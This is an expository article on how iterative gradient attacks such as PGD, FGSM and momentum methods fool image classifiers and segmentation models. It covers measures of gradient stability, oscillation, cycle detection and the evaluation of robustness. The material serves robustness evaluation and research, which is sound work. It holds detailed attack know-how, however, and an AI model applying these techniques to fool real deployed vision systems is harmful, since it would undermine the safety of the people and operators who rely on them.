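# Gradient stability in iterative adversarial attacks and its effect on attack strength

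## How an iterative gradient attack works and what makes it strong

An adversarial attack alters a machine-learning model's input, usually by an amount too small for a person to notice, to make the model give a wrong output. Researchers use these attacks to test robustness, which is how accurate a model remains when each input is replaced with the worst one near it. The usual attacks on image models compute the gradient, which measures how the model's error would respond to a tiny change in each input value. They then shift the input slightly in the direction that raises the error and repeat the process from the new input.

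That direction can change from one step to the next. If it swings back and forth, later steps undo earlier ones and the attack makes little progress for the computation it uses. Gradient stability is the degree to which the direction persists across steps, and several attacks are based on the idea that greater stability makes an attack stronger.

A test of robustness needs a limit on what the attacker may do, since an unlimited attacker could replace the image. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) call the assumptions about the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities a threat model. Gradient attacks normally assume complete knowledge of the model (a "white-box" setting). The most common limit on capability uses the ℓ∞ norm, under which no input value may change by more than a perturbation budget ε. For images with values between 0 and 1, a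 typical ε is 8/255. Carlini and colleagues concede that such limits match real threats poorly, but defend them because they are exact enough to test against.

### From logits to the input gradient

A classifier with K classes ends in K real numbers, the logits, and predicts the class with the largest. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities that sum to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

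Logits of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1 give probabilities of 0.659, 0.242 and 0.099. Cross-entropy is the standard loss for both training and attacking classifiers. It equals −log p_y, where p_y is the probability of the true class y. If the first class is the true one, the loss is 0.417. If p_y fell to 0.01, the loss would be 4.6, and it grows without bound as p_y approaches 0.

The derivative of cross-entropy with respect to a logit is p_k for each wrong class and p_y − 1 for the true class, so −0.341, 0.242 and 0.099 in the example. To raise the loss, one pushes the first logit down and the other two up. The attacker controls only the pixels, though, and backpropagation (the chain rule, working from the output layer back to the input) connects the two. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write the result as a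 weighted sum:

$$\nabla_x L = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

This is the input gradient, with one entry for every input value. As the input changes, the probabilities in the sum change, and the gradients of the logits may change too. Either change can alter the direction of the input gradient.

### One iteration of projected gradient descent

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step of size ε along the signs of the input gradient. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) treated the attack as a search for the permitted perturbation with the highest loss, and approached this maximisation problem with many smaller steps. This method is called projected gradient descent (PGD), although it ascends the loss, which is equivalent to descending the negative loss.

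Each iteration starts with a forward pass, in which the model turns the current input into logits. The attack computes the loss from them, and a backward pass yields the input gradient. The attack keeps only the sign of each entry, multiplies it by the step size α and adds the result to the input. Any value that now lies more than ε from its original goes back to the nearest permitted value, which is the projection. Finally, clipping moves anything below 0 up to 0 and anything above 1 down to 1. In one line:

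$$x^{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}\left(\Pi_{\varepsilon}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x^{t}, y)\right)\right)\right)$$

Here x^t is the input after t iterations, and Π_ε is the projection into the ε ball around the clean image. Many implementations begin at a random point inside the ball.

Take three pixel values partway through an attack, with ε = 0.03 and α = 0.01:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
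|---|---|---|---|
| Clean value | 0.500 | 0.200 | 0.990 |
| Current value | 0.510 | 0.175 | 0.995 |
| Gradient | 0.8 | −0.002 | 0.05 |
| Sign | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| After the step | 0.520 | 0.165 | 1.005 |
| After projection | 0.520 | 0.170 | 1.005 |
| After clipping | 0.520 | 0.170 | 1.000 |

Pixel 1 moves by the full step. The ε limit restricts how far pixel 2 moves, and the top of the valid range restricts pixel 3. The gradient at pixel 1 is 400 times as large as at pixel 2, but the sign step is the same size for both before these limits apply.

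The sign step ignores the size of each gradient component because the signs alone give the direction of steepest change under the ℓ∞ norm, as *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) explains. To first order, a small change d raises the loss by the sum of g_i·d_i over all input values, where g is the gradient. If no d_i may exceed α in size, the sum is largest when every d_i has size α and the same sign as g_i.

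The rule can waste iterations when the gradient's sign reverses. If the gradient at pixel 1 is negative at the next iteration, the value returns to 0.510, and the two iterations leave that pixel unchanged. At pixel 2, a gradient change of just over 0.002 could reverse the sign, and the pixel would still move by a full α.

### Uniform scaling and relative weights

Multiplying the whole loss by a positive constant c multiplies every entry of the gradient g by c, but leaves the signs unchanged, so sign(c·g) = sign(g). With c = 1,000, the gradient in the table becomes 800, −2 and 50, and the attack takes the same step. Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022) note in *SegPGD*, when they plot the losses of their attack, that the scale is irrelevant because the attack uses only signs. Summing the loss terms therefore has the same effect as averaging them.

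Scaling the terms of a loss can alter a sign-based attack only by changing their relative weights. Suppose the loss has two terms whose derivatives with respect to one input value are +3 and −2. The total is +1, so the attack increases the value. Multiplying both terms by five gives +5, and the value still increases. Halving only the first term gives 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, and the value decreases. Dividing the logits by a constant also changes the attack. Because softmax is not linear, the division alters the probabilities, which are the weights in the input gradient.

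An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong answer, so it increases the loss computed against the true label. A targeted attack succeeds only with one particular wrong answer, so it replaces the true label with the desired one and decreases the loss. *CosPGD* (Agnihotri, Jung and Keuper, 2023) implements the decrease by multiplying the step size α by −1, which reverses every step.

### Attacking every pixel of an image

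Semantic segmentation classifies every pixel in an image, for example as road or pedestrian. The model returns K logits for each pixel, and softmax and cross-entropy apply to each pixel separately. An attack then maximises the sum or mean of the pixel losses. According to Croce, Singh and Hein (2023) in *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*, an attack must flip 100,000 or more predictions per image, ideally within a few iterations. All of these predictions depend on one shared perturbation, so the gradients of different pixel losses can have opposite signs at the same input value. Pixels that the model already gets wrong can also dominate the sum.

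Two scores measure the damage. Pixel accuracy is the share of pixels that the model labels correctly. Intersection over union (IoU) is specific to a class s. It divides the correctly labelled pixels of the class by all pixels that either belong to it or carry its label in the prediction:

$$\mathrm{IoU}_s = \frac{TP_s}{TP_s + FP_s + FN_s}$$

TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives. mIoU is the mean IoU over classes. The usual practice is to count pixels over the whole test set before dividing, instead of averaging image by image.

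Pixel accuracy and mIoU can differ widely. If a test set has 90 road pixels and 10 pedestrian pixels, and an attack makes the model label every pixel as road, pixel accuracy is still 90%. But the IoU is 0.9 for road and 0 for pedestrian, so mIoU is 45%. Croce and colleagues report a similar gap on the PASCAL-VOC dataset, where their ensemble of attacks, with ε = 8/255, lowered one robust model's pixel accuracy from 92.7% to 71.7% and its mIoU from 75.9% to 34.6%.

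An attacker trying to lower mIoU should therefore weight pixels differently from one trying to lower accuracy. The IoU of a class is at most the share of its pixels that the model labels correctly, so mIoU is at most the average of those shares. Croce and colleagues use this bound to build a loss that weights each pixel by one over the number of pixels of its class in the training images, so that rare classes count as much as common ones.

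### Strength within a budget

Robust accuracy is the share of images that a model classifies correctly under every perturbation in the ε ball. Checking every perturbation is computationally intractable in general. An attack gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, as Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) explain in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*. Each image that the attack fools is vulnerable, but an image that withstands it may still be fooled by a better one. A weak attack leaves the bound too high, so the model looks more robust than it is.

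More iterations can tighten the bound, but each requires a forward and a backward pass. Doldo and colleagues follow a long-standing recommendation of at least 1,000 iterations, and estimate that a test of this length on ImageNet takes as many passes as 100 epochs of training. For one large ConvNeXt model, their standard PGD run needed 29 million iterations, nearly all of them on images for which the attack never succeeded. When it did succeed, it took a median of three iterations. But some images require thousands, so a short test would miss them.

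*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) gives an example of how a short test can overstate a defence's strength. The defence was an ensemble of small networks for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, and its developers had reported 48.4% accuracy under attack. Accuracy fell to 20% with 50 iterations and to 10% with 250. Further iterations had no effect, but repeating the attack three times for each image lowered accuracy to 7%. A different attack, which starts from a misclassified image and works back towards the clean one, lowered it to zero.

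So a plateau shows only that one particular attack has stopped improving, and the model may be weaker than it suggests. Mądry and colleagues found that their PGD runs levelled off quickly and reached very similar losses from different random starts, and they conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better. Three years later, Croce and Hein tested over 50 published models with an ensemble of attacks that included APGD, a version of PGD with momentum and a shrinking step size. For 13 models, they found robust accuracy more than 10% below the published figure. Poor evaluations by the original developers explain part of that gap, so it does not refute the conjecture, but it is a reason not to trust a single PGD run.

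Segmentation attacks need even more iterations. According to *TsallisPGD* (Matyasko, Lou and colleagues, 2026), attacks that simply carried PGD over from classification often need hundreds of iterations, and early results with them led to a mistaken belief that segmentation models are inherently more robust than classification models. Gu and colleagues reported in 2022 that the mIoU of an adversarially trained model on Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, could drop to near zero within 100 iterations. Adversarial training also benefits from attacks that are strong in few steps, because it runs an attack inside every training update. With k attack steps, it takes about k + 1 times as much computation as ordinary training.

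An attack's strength means little unless the perturbation budget ε and the number of iterations are stated. A fair comparison fixes both and measures which attack leaves the lower accuracy or mIoU. In their tests, Matyasko and colleagues also give every attack the same optimiser, 300 iterations and one random start, so that only the loss differs.

### Two meanings of stability

The literature on attacks uses "stable" for two properties of a gradient. Gradient stability refers to one of them, the persistence of the gradient's direction between iterations. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, measures it by the cosine similarity of successive gradients, where values near 1 indicate a steady direction and negative values an oscillating one. Agnihotri and colleagues argue that the gradient in their attack changes smoothly from step to step, which is a closely related property.

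The other property is whether the computer can evaluate the gradient without large rounding error. Croce and Hein describe how this fails for very confident models. Suppose the logits are 20, 0 and 0, and the first class is the true one. The exact value of p_y − 1 is about −4 × 10⁻⁹. Single-precision numbers just below 1 are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so the computer rounds p_y to exactly 1, and the true class's term in the input gradient becomes zero. If the gap between the logits is wide enough, the other terms become zero too. Multiplying the loss by a constant does not restore terms that have already rounded to zero.

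A gradient's accuracy and stability do not always occur together. Near a ridge in the loss, an accurately computed gradient may reverse direction from one iteration to the next. A gradient that has rounded to zero at every input value is the same at each iteration, but the attack then changes no pixels.

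## Measuring how much the gradient changes between iterations

Researchers measure gradient stability by using a single number to compare the input gradients at two successive iterations, g_t and g_{t+1}. They average this number over many images and often plot it against the iteration. The choice of measure matters because a gradient can change size but keep its direction, or change direction but keep all the signs that PGD uses. As a result, two measures can rank the same attacks in opposite orders.

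### Distance, sign flips and cosine

The absolute distance between successive gradients is the length of their difference:

$$D_t = \lVert g_{t+1} - g_t \rVert_2$$

The sign-flip rate is the share of the n input values at which the gradient's sign differs between the two iterations:

$$F_t = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[\mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1,i}) \neq \mathrm{sign}(g_{t,i})\right]$$

The successive-gradient cosine depends only on the angle between the gradients. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite:

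$$C_t = \frac{\langle g_t, g_{t+1}\rangle}{\lVert g_t\rVert_2\,\lVert g_{t+1}\rVert_2}$$

Suppose an image has four input values, and the gradient at one iteration is (4, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1). The table lists four possible gradients for the next iteration.

| Next gradient | Change | Distance | Sign-flip rate | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) | All entries shrink tenfold | 3.60 | 0% | 1.00 |
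| (4, −0.1, −0.1, −0.1) | The three small entries reverse | 0.35 | 75% | 0.996 |
| (0.1, 4, 0.1, 0.1) | The first two entries swap | 5.52 | 0% | 0.05 |
| (−4, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | The large entry reverses | 8.00 | 25% | −0.996 |

When the small entries change sign, the gradient barely changes by distance or cosine, but its sign-flip rate is the highest in the table. When the first two entries swap, the cosine falls almost to zero, but PGD takes the same step as before because every sign is still positive.

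Another problem with absolute distance is that it depends on the scale of the loss. Multiplying the loss by 0.1 makes both gradients ten times shorter and cuts D by 90%, although the sign step stays the same. An attack that gives most pixels a weight below 1 may therefore show a smaller distance just because its gradients are shorter.

The same problem affects comparisons between models. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (Zou, Singelée et al., 2026) compares image classifiers trained by ordinary supervised learning with classifiers trained by reinforcement learning, in which the model guesses a label and earns a reward if the guess is right. Under PGD, the supervised model's gradients had a length of about 0.6 and a successive cosine of about 0.8, while the reinforcement-learning model's had a length of about 0.1 and a successive cosine of about −0.2.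 If the lengths stay constant between iterations, these values imply distances of about 0.38 for the supervised model and 0.15 for the reinforcement-learning model. By absolute distance, the reinforcement-learning model would seem more than twice as steady, even though its gradient partly reverses at each iteration.

Scaling each gradient to length 1 before taking the difference removes this effect. The distance then equals √(2(1 − C)), so it contains the same information as the cosine.

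For PGD under the ℓ∞ limit, the sign-flip rate F describes the attack's movement more directly than the cosine between gradients. If no gradient entry is zero, the cosine between two successive sign steps is 1 − 2F. The steps are perpendicular when half the signs flip, and they begin to undo each other when more than half flip. This holds before projection and clipping, which can shorten or cancel the movement at individual input values.

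But the sign-flip rate counts every flip equally, however little the entry affects the loss. W, the share of the new gradient's total absolute size in the flipped entries, is a better measure of the flips' effect. To first order, repeating the previous sign step would achieve a fraction 1 − 2W of the largest possible increase in the loss. In the second row of the table, three quarters of the signs have flipped, but W is only 0.3/4.3, or 7%, so the old step would achieve 86% of the largest possible increase. In the last row, only one sign has flipped, but W is 93%, and repeating the old step would lower the loss.

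An experiment by Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018), in *Prior Convictions*, suggests that an attack can succeed even when many gradient signs are wrong. They attacked 1,000 ImageNet images with a single FGSM step at ε = 0.05. They set a randomly chosen 20% of the signs correctly and the rest at random. About half of the random signs would be wrong, or some 40% of all signs. The step still fooled the classifier on more than 60% of the images. These were errors within one step on an undefended model, and an attack on an adversarially trained model might tolerate fewer. Still, a high sign-flip rate alone is weak evidence that an attack is failing, especially if the flips are scattered across the image.

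The cosine has the opposite bias, since a few large entries can determine it. It suits attacks under an ℓ2 limit, which restricts the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation. These attacks usually step along the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, so the cosine between gradients is also the cosine between steps before projection. The cosine is undefined if either gradient is zero at every input value, which rounding can cause.

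### What a comparison of neighbouring steps leaves out

Even a perfect measure of the change between two iterations would not determine how far an attack gets. Zou and colleagues write the attack's net movement after τ iterations, R, in terms of its individual steps. If step i has length ℓ_i, and θ_ij is the angle between steps i and j, then

$$R^2 = \sum_{i} \ell_i^2 + 2\sum_{i<j} \ell_i \ell_j \cos\theta_{ij}$$

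The second sum covers every pair of steps, while the successive-gradient cosine covers only neighbouring pairs. In two dimensions, with steps of length 1, an attack that turns 30 degrees in the same direction at every iteration has a cosine of 0.87 between neighbouring steps, but it returns to its starting point after 12 steps. If the steps instead alternate between 60 degrees to the left and right of a fixed line, the cosine is −0.5, but the attack moves 6 units along the line in 12 steps.

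Zou and colleagues therefore define path coherence, a weighted average over all pairs of steps, and treat the neighbouring cosine as a proxy for it. Path coherence is about 0.18 for the zigzag and −0.09 for the closed polygon, so it ranks them correctly by net movement. It uses the steps after projection, whereas a cosine between gradients does not account for what the projection removes.

That omission can make a stalled attack look ideal. Suppose PGD has pushed every input value to its limit, and the gradient still points outwards at each one. The projection returns the same image, so the next gradient is identical, the distance and sign-flip rate are 0, and the cosine is 1, whether or not the attack has fooled the model. A late rise in the cosine may therefore mean only that fewer input values are still moving.

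The cosine also depends on the step size α. Smaller steps keep successive inputs closer together, where a smooth loss has similar gradients, so reducing α usually raises the cosine but does not necessarily improve the attack. Ilyas and colleagues measured a cosine of about 0.9 along attacks on ImageNet that used estimated gradients and the step size of an earlier attack. Successive gradients were still correlated at a step size of 4.0, a typical value for the whole perturbation budget in their ℓ2 setting. They were attacking models whose gradients they could not compute, and the correlation let them use the previous gradient as a starting estimate for the next. The cosine varies with the model, the norm and the step size, so their 0.9 is not a benchmark for PGD in general.

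### The cosine between one step and many

Another measure compares the perturbation after one step with the perturbation at the end of a longer attack. Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, used FGSM for the single step and PGD with ten iterations for the longer attack, and averaged their cosine over images:

$$S = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\cos\left(\delta_{\mathrm{FGSM}}(x,y),\ \delta_{\mathrm{PGD}}(x,y)\right)\right]$$

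Here δ is the change each attack makes to the clean image x. A high S means the gradient at the clean image already pointed roughly toward where the longer attack ended. Gomes proposed the measure as a test for gradient masking, in which a model's gradients fail to lead attacks to adversarial examples that exist nearby.

The measure worked well for that purpose on CIFAR-10 models at ε = 8/255. A model adversarially trained with FGSM at twice that budget kept 77% accuracy under FGSM and 0% under PGD, and its S was 0.07. A model trained against PGD kept 35% under FGSM and 29.5% under PGD, and its S was 0.72. Across the study, models with a lower S tended to have a larger gap between their accuracy under FGSM and their accuracy under stronger attacks.

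S is a poor guide to robustness itself. Gomes trained one model with a penalty on how strongly its outputs respond to small input changes. It had an S of 0.67 and 10% accuracy under AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's ensemble of attacks. A published defence trained with additional unlabelled images had almost the same S, 0.68, but 57% accuracy. S also depends on training time. An undefended ResNet-18 scored 0.29 after 20 epochs and 0.06 after 100, though AutoAttack reduced both versions to zero accuracy. Gomes also warns that scores vary with the architecture, so each architecture needs its own reference value from a model known to be robust.

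S also does not measure stability between iterations. An attack can zigzag for ten steps and still finish near the FGSM perturbation, which gives a high S. An attack that turns once after the first step and then continues steadily in the new direction can end with a low S. If several perturbations that are far apart raise the loss equally, S depends on which one PGD reaches.

Gomes's second measure, PGD collinearity, comes closer to measuring stability. It averages the cosine between the perturbations of consecutive iterations. After 100 epochs, the undefended ResNet-18 scored 0.04 and the PGD-trained model 0.59. The definition does not make clear whether a perturbation is the latest step or the total change so far. If the attack starts from the clean image, totals built from perpendicular steps would have a cosine of at least 0.7, because each total includes the previous one. The score of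 0.04 is therefore easier to explain if Gomes compared individual steps. For sign steps before projection, it would mean that an average of 48% of the signs flipped between iterations.

### Activations can settle while gradients change

Hou, Gao and Liu (2025), in *Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget*, a paper for the ICLR 2026 conference, measured change inside the network instead of in its input gradient. They attacked ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-10 and recorded the activations, the values that pass from layer to layer during the forward pass. For each layer l they computed the relative change

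$$\frac{\lVert a_t^{(l)} - a_{t-1}^{(l)}\rVert}{\lVert a_t^{(l)}\rVert}$$

where a_t is the vector of activations that enter the layer at iteration t. The ratio fell rapidly over the first iterations, at a pace that varied between layers. It was markedly smaller for an adversarially trained model than for a normally trained one. Hou and colleagues use this redundancy to save computation, by recomputing a layer only when its input has changed by more than a set threshold.

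Similar activations do not guarantee similar gradients. Many networks, including ResNet-18, use the ReLU function, which leaves positive values unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. If the input to a ReLU falls from 0.001 to −0.001, its output barely changes, but its derivative drops from 1 to 0, which removes that unit's contribution to the gradient. Many such switches could change the direction of the input gradient while the activations stay nearly the same, so measuring activations cannot replace comparing gradients directly.

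### Durgule's test of stability as a sign of robustness

Durgule tested whether a gradient that remains steady under attack indicates anything about a model's robustness. The tests used Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of 28 × 28 greyscale images of clothing in ten classes. All three models had the same small architecture with two convolutional layers. Durgule trained one on clean images only and two on an equal mix of clean and adversarial losses. The adversarial examples came from 20-step PGD, with ε = 0.1 for one model and ε = 0.2 for the other.

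To evaluate robustness, Durgule ran 20-step PGD on all 10,000 test images with three random starts, and counted an image as robust only if it survived all three. The results were:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.1 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 91.61% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.1 | 86.02% | 72.98% | 8.35% |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.2 | 84.43% | 75.26% | 68.24% |

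Durgule measured gradient stability on 3,000 images per model, all of which the model classified correctly before the attack. PGD ran from one random start per image and took 20 steps of size ε/4. Durgule recorded the loss and the cosine similarity between successive gradients at every iteration, and also the iteration at which the prediction first became wrong (the steps to failure).

The two adversarially trained models had similar loss curves, with final mean losses of 0.388 and 0.440, but their gradients behaved very differently. At the first step, the mean cosine was 0.758 (standard deviation 0.208 across images) for the model trained at ε = 0.1 and 0.198 (standard deviation 0.300) for the model trained at ε = 0.2. The first model's cosine remained high throughout, while the second model's gradually rose. The clean-trained model's cosine began at a moderate level and then fell. This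 decline had little effect on the outcome because PGD fooled the model on most images at the first step.

Durgule argues that neither the loss curve nor the cosine measures robustness on its own, noting that the two adversarially trained models had similar losses but robust accuracies of 8.35% and 68.24%. However, those accuracies are for ε = 0.2, while the plotted loss curves are for ε = 0.1, where the models were almost equally robust (72.98% and 75.26%) and similar losses would be expected. A proper test would compare the loss curves at ε = 0.2. Durgule also recorded the attacks at ε = 0.2 but presents only the curves for ε = 0.1.

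This objection does not affect the argument about the cosine. At the same ε = 0.1, two models with nearly equal robust accuracy had first-step cosines of 0.758 and 0.198. A reliable indicator of robustness should not differ so much between them. Durgule suggests that training with larger perturbations flattened the loss surface, so that the attack's direction varied at first and became consistent only later. This is plausible because the direction of a very small gradient can change easily, but the study does not report gradient lengths, which would help to check it.

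Durgule concludes that steps to failure separated the models most clearly. The clean-trained model mostly failed after one update, while many images survived all 20 with the model trained at ε = 0.2. For the two adversarially trained models, though, few images failed, which limited how much the measure could differ between them. About 85% and 89% of their correctly classified images survived even the stronger test with three starts (robust accuracy divided by clean accuracy), so at most about 15% and 11% could have a failure time. The gap in survival largely repeats the gap in robust accuracy. Steps to failure do add information about when images fail, which can help in choosing an iteration budget.

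The study covers one simple dataset and one small network, so the size of the cosine gap may differ in larger models. Even so, its counterexample shows that similar robustness does not require similar gradient stability.

### Comparing models and comparing attacks

Durgule kept the attack fixed and changed the model. This design can test whether gradient stability indicates robustness, but it provides little evidence about whether a steadier gradient makes an attack stronger. Changing the model alters both the gradients and the set of perturbations that fool the model, so either could account for a difference in accuracy.

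The reinforcement-learning study illustrates the difficulty. On CIFAR-10, PGD reduced the supervised model's accuracy to 5%, but the reinforcement-learning model, which has an unstable gradient, kept 56%. Under APGD with cross-entropy, their accuracies were almost the same, at 15.4% and 16.7%. The supervised model did better under APGD than under PGD, which suggests that the attacks had different perturbation budgets, so only comparisons within each attack are reliable. Zou and colleagues also tested the reinforcement-learning model on adversarial images that PGD had produced on the supervised model, which reduced its accuracy to 8.3%. In the same set of tests, attacking the reinforcement-learning model directly with PGD reduced its accuracy only to 49%.

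So the reinforcement-learning model had many adversarial examples that PGD failed to find using the model's gradients. The low cosine similarity between successive gradients suggested that the attack might be failing, and it would have been a mistake to read it as evidence of robustness. Instability may not fully explain the failure, however. The gradients were also about six times shorter, so each step raised the loss less to first order, and Zou and colleagues attribute PGD's failure to both properties.

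Comparing attacks on one model avoids part of this problem. If the images and perturbation budget are also the same, the set of successful perturbations is identical for every attack, so any difference in final accuracy comes from how well each attack searches. Agnihotri and colleagues compare PGD, SegPGD and CosPGD in this way on one segmentation model. They plot both the absolute distance between gradients, which depends on the scale of each loss, and the change in gradient direction, which is more informative for attacks that use only the gradient's signs. Showing that gradient stability affects attack strength would need more controls, because changing the loss can alter which pixels an attack favours as well as how steady its gradient is.

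## Fixed-size sign steps, oscillation, and the use of momentum and shrinking steps

Changing the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into steps, avoids this complication because every attack still maximises the same loss. PGD's rule causes some of the reversals. Its steps stay the same size however close it is to a maximum, so it can overshoot repeatedly even when the loss is smooth.

### Oscillation on a smooth loss

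Suppose PGD maximises L(x) = −(x − 0.37)² from x = 0 with steps of 0.25. The gradient, −2(x − 0.37), is positive below 0.37 and negative above it.

| Iteration | x | Gradient | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.74 | −0.1369 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.24 | −0.0144 |
| 2 | 0.50 | −0.26 | −0.0169 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.24 | −0.0144 |
| 4 | 0.50 | −0.26 | −0.0169 |

The attack alternates between 0.25 and 0.5 for as long as it runs. If the step is halved to 0.125, the attack moves from either point to 0.375, only 0.005 from the maximum. But the gradient there is slightly negative, so the next step leads back to 0.25. To benefit from the smaller step, the attack has to save its best point or keep shrinking the step.

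If we add a second coordinate y, which also starts at 0 and may not exceed 1, and change the loss to −(x − 0.37)² + y, the gradient in y is always 1. Each step therefore raises y by 0.25 and adds 0.25 to the loss. Meanwhile x alternates as before, but each reversal changes the loss by only 0.0025. The loss keeps rising almost as fast as it can even though half of the gradient signs flip at every iteration, so these flips are harmless.

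After four steps, y reaches its limit, and the projection cancels any further change in y. The attack then alternates between (0.25, 1) and (0.5, 1) and makes no more progress. The sign-flip rate is still 50% and the cosine between successive gradients is still 0.88, the same as while the loss was rising, so neither measure can be used to detect the stall.

In a real attack, most coordinates soon reach the ε boundary. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023) measured this in *Rethinking PGD Attack*, using an adversarially trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. They found 32% of the perturbation values at their limit after one PGD step and 87% after seven. A value at its limit moves only if its gradient changes sign, and then it moves inwards by a full step.

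### Exact cycles and early stopping

PGD can also return to exactly the same image. If it starts from the clean image with a step of ε/4, and we ignore clipping to the valid pixel range, each perturbation value is always one of nine multiples of ε/4 between −ε and ε. There are finitely many combinations of these values, and the next image depends only on the current one, so a long enough run must repeat itself. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values and so 9^3072 combinations, which means the first repeat could in principle come extremely late. In practice, cycles often appear within a hundred iterations.

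Doldo and colleagues suggest that this happens because the loss often peaks outside the ε ball, so the attack stays at the boundary and alternates between two points on either side of the best permitted point. They also saw longer cycles, more often on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 than on the larger images of ImageNet, but none in the interior of the ball.

They also measured the stability of the gradient's signs, but show the result for only one CIFAR-10 model. As PGD stopped making progress and entered a cycle of length two, the cosine between successive signed gradients settled at a fairly high value, near 0.7, while the cosine between signed gradients two iterations apart rose to 1. No gradient entry was zero, so a cosine of 0.7 means that 15% of the signs flipped at each iteration. The other 85% of the input values must have been at a limit of their allowed range, because otherwise they would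 have kept moving in the same direction.

To detect a cycle, Doldo and colleagues store a hash (a short numerical fingerprint) of each perturbation. The attack stops and records a success if it fools the model, or a failure if the new hash matches a stored one. Stopping at a repeated hash does not change the result, because PGD would only revisit images that have already failed to fool the model.

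The guarantee requires each step to depend only on the current image. It fails with momentum, because the next step also depends on earlier ones, and with a changing step size or a model with random outputs. Two different perturbations could in principle share a hash, which would stop a run too early, but the robust accuracies matched those of plain PGD on all 12 models that Doldo and colleagues tested.

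With a limit of 1,000 iterations per image, the savings varied widely:

| Dataset | Models | Reduction in PGD iterations |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 5 | 42% for one model, 90–92% for the others |
| CIFAR-10 | 3 | 46%, 95% and 96% |
| CIFAR-100 | 4 | Under 2% for two models, about 96% for the others |

For the large ConvNeXt model, cycle detection cut the total from 29.1 million iterations to 2.7 million without changing the robust accuracy of 58.15%. For images that withstood the attack, a cycle appeared after a median of 82 iterations. On the two CIFAR-100 models with almost no saving, the median was the full 1,000. Even with a limit of 100 iterations, cycle detection saved 20–60% in several cases.

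A cycle shows only that PGD will fail from that starting point with that step size, so the image may still be vulnerable. Doldo and colleagues also tried using the saved iterations to restart from a random point whenever a cycle appeared. With 500 iterations per image, this lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.34 percentage points on seven CIFAR models, which means that a few images that had led PGD into a cycle were vulnerable.

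### Momentum

Momentum bases each step on a running sum of gradients instead of the latest gradient alone. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, introduced the version that most later attacks build on:

$$m^{t+1} = \mu\, m^{t} + \frac{\nabla_x L(x^t, y)}{\lVert \nabla_x L(x^t, y)\rVert_1}, \qquad x^{t+1} = x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(m^{t+1})$$

Here m is the momentum, which starts at zero, and μ sets how quickly old gradients fade. The update divides each gradient by the sum of its entries' absolute values, because gradient sizes vary between iterations and a large one could otherwise dominate the momentum. Dong and colleagues used μ = 1, which weights all past normalized gradients equally.

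Momentum helps when gradients that alternate in sign only partly cancel. If the scaled gradient at one pixel alternates between 0.03 and −0.01, PGD alternately raises and lowers the pixel by equal amounts. With μ = 1, the momentum is 0.03, 0.02, 0.05, 0.04 and so on, so every step goes up, in the direction of the average gradient.

In the one-dimensional example, however, momentum worsens the overshoot. Scaling reduces every gradient to +1 or −1. By the time x first passes the maximum, the momentum is 2, and it takes two opposing gradients to cancel it. The attack therefore continues to 0.75, then returns to 0, and repeats this path every eight iterations. It reverses direction far less often than PGD but moves further from the maximum at 0.37.

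Dong and colleagues compared an iterative sign attack with and without momentum on ImageNet, using ten iterations and ε = 16/255. They tested the same adversarial images on the model whose gradients they had used (white-box) and on a different model (transfer). The table gives results for three undefended source models, with ResNet-152 as the transfer target.

| Source model | White-box, no momentum | White-box, momentum | Transfer, no momentum | Transfer, momentum |
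|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 16.2% | 35.6% |
| Inception v4 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.3% | 46.3% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 99.6% | 99.5% | 22.8% | 50.6% |

Momentum more than doubled transfer success in these cases. The white-box results cannot show whether momentum made the attack stronger, because the attack succeeded on nearly every image with or without it.

Dong and colleagues measured stability on Inception v3 as the cosine between successive perturbations, and found it was higher with momentum. They argue that steadier steps avoid weaknesses peculiar to the source model, and also offer a second explanation, that steadier steps produce larger perturbations. Their step size was ε/10, so a pixel could change by the full ε only if all ten steps went the same way. If three went the opposite way, it would change by only 0.4ε. The attacks with and without momentum had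 the same ε but probably produced perturbations of different sizes, which may account for some of the gain in transfer.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Global Momentum Initialization*, compared gradients across iterations more fully. The cosine similarity between gradients was close to zero without momentum, but rose quickly and levelled off once momentum had accumulated. Gradients in the first few iterations were still less similar to those in neighbouring iterations than later gradients were, which Wang and colleagues took as a sign that the attack starts with too little momentum.

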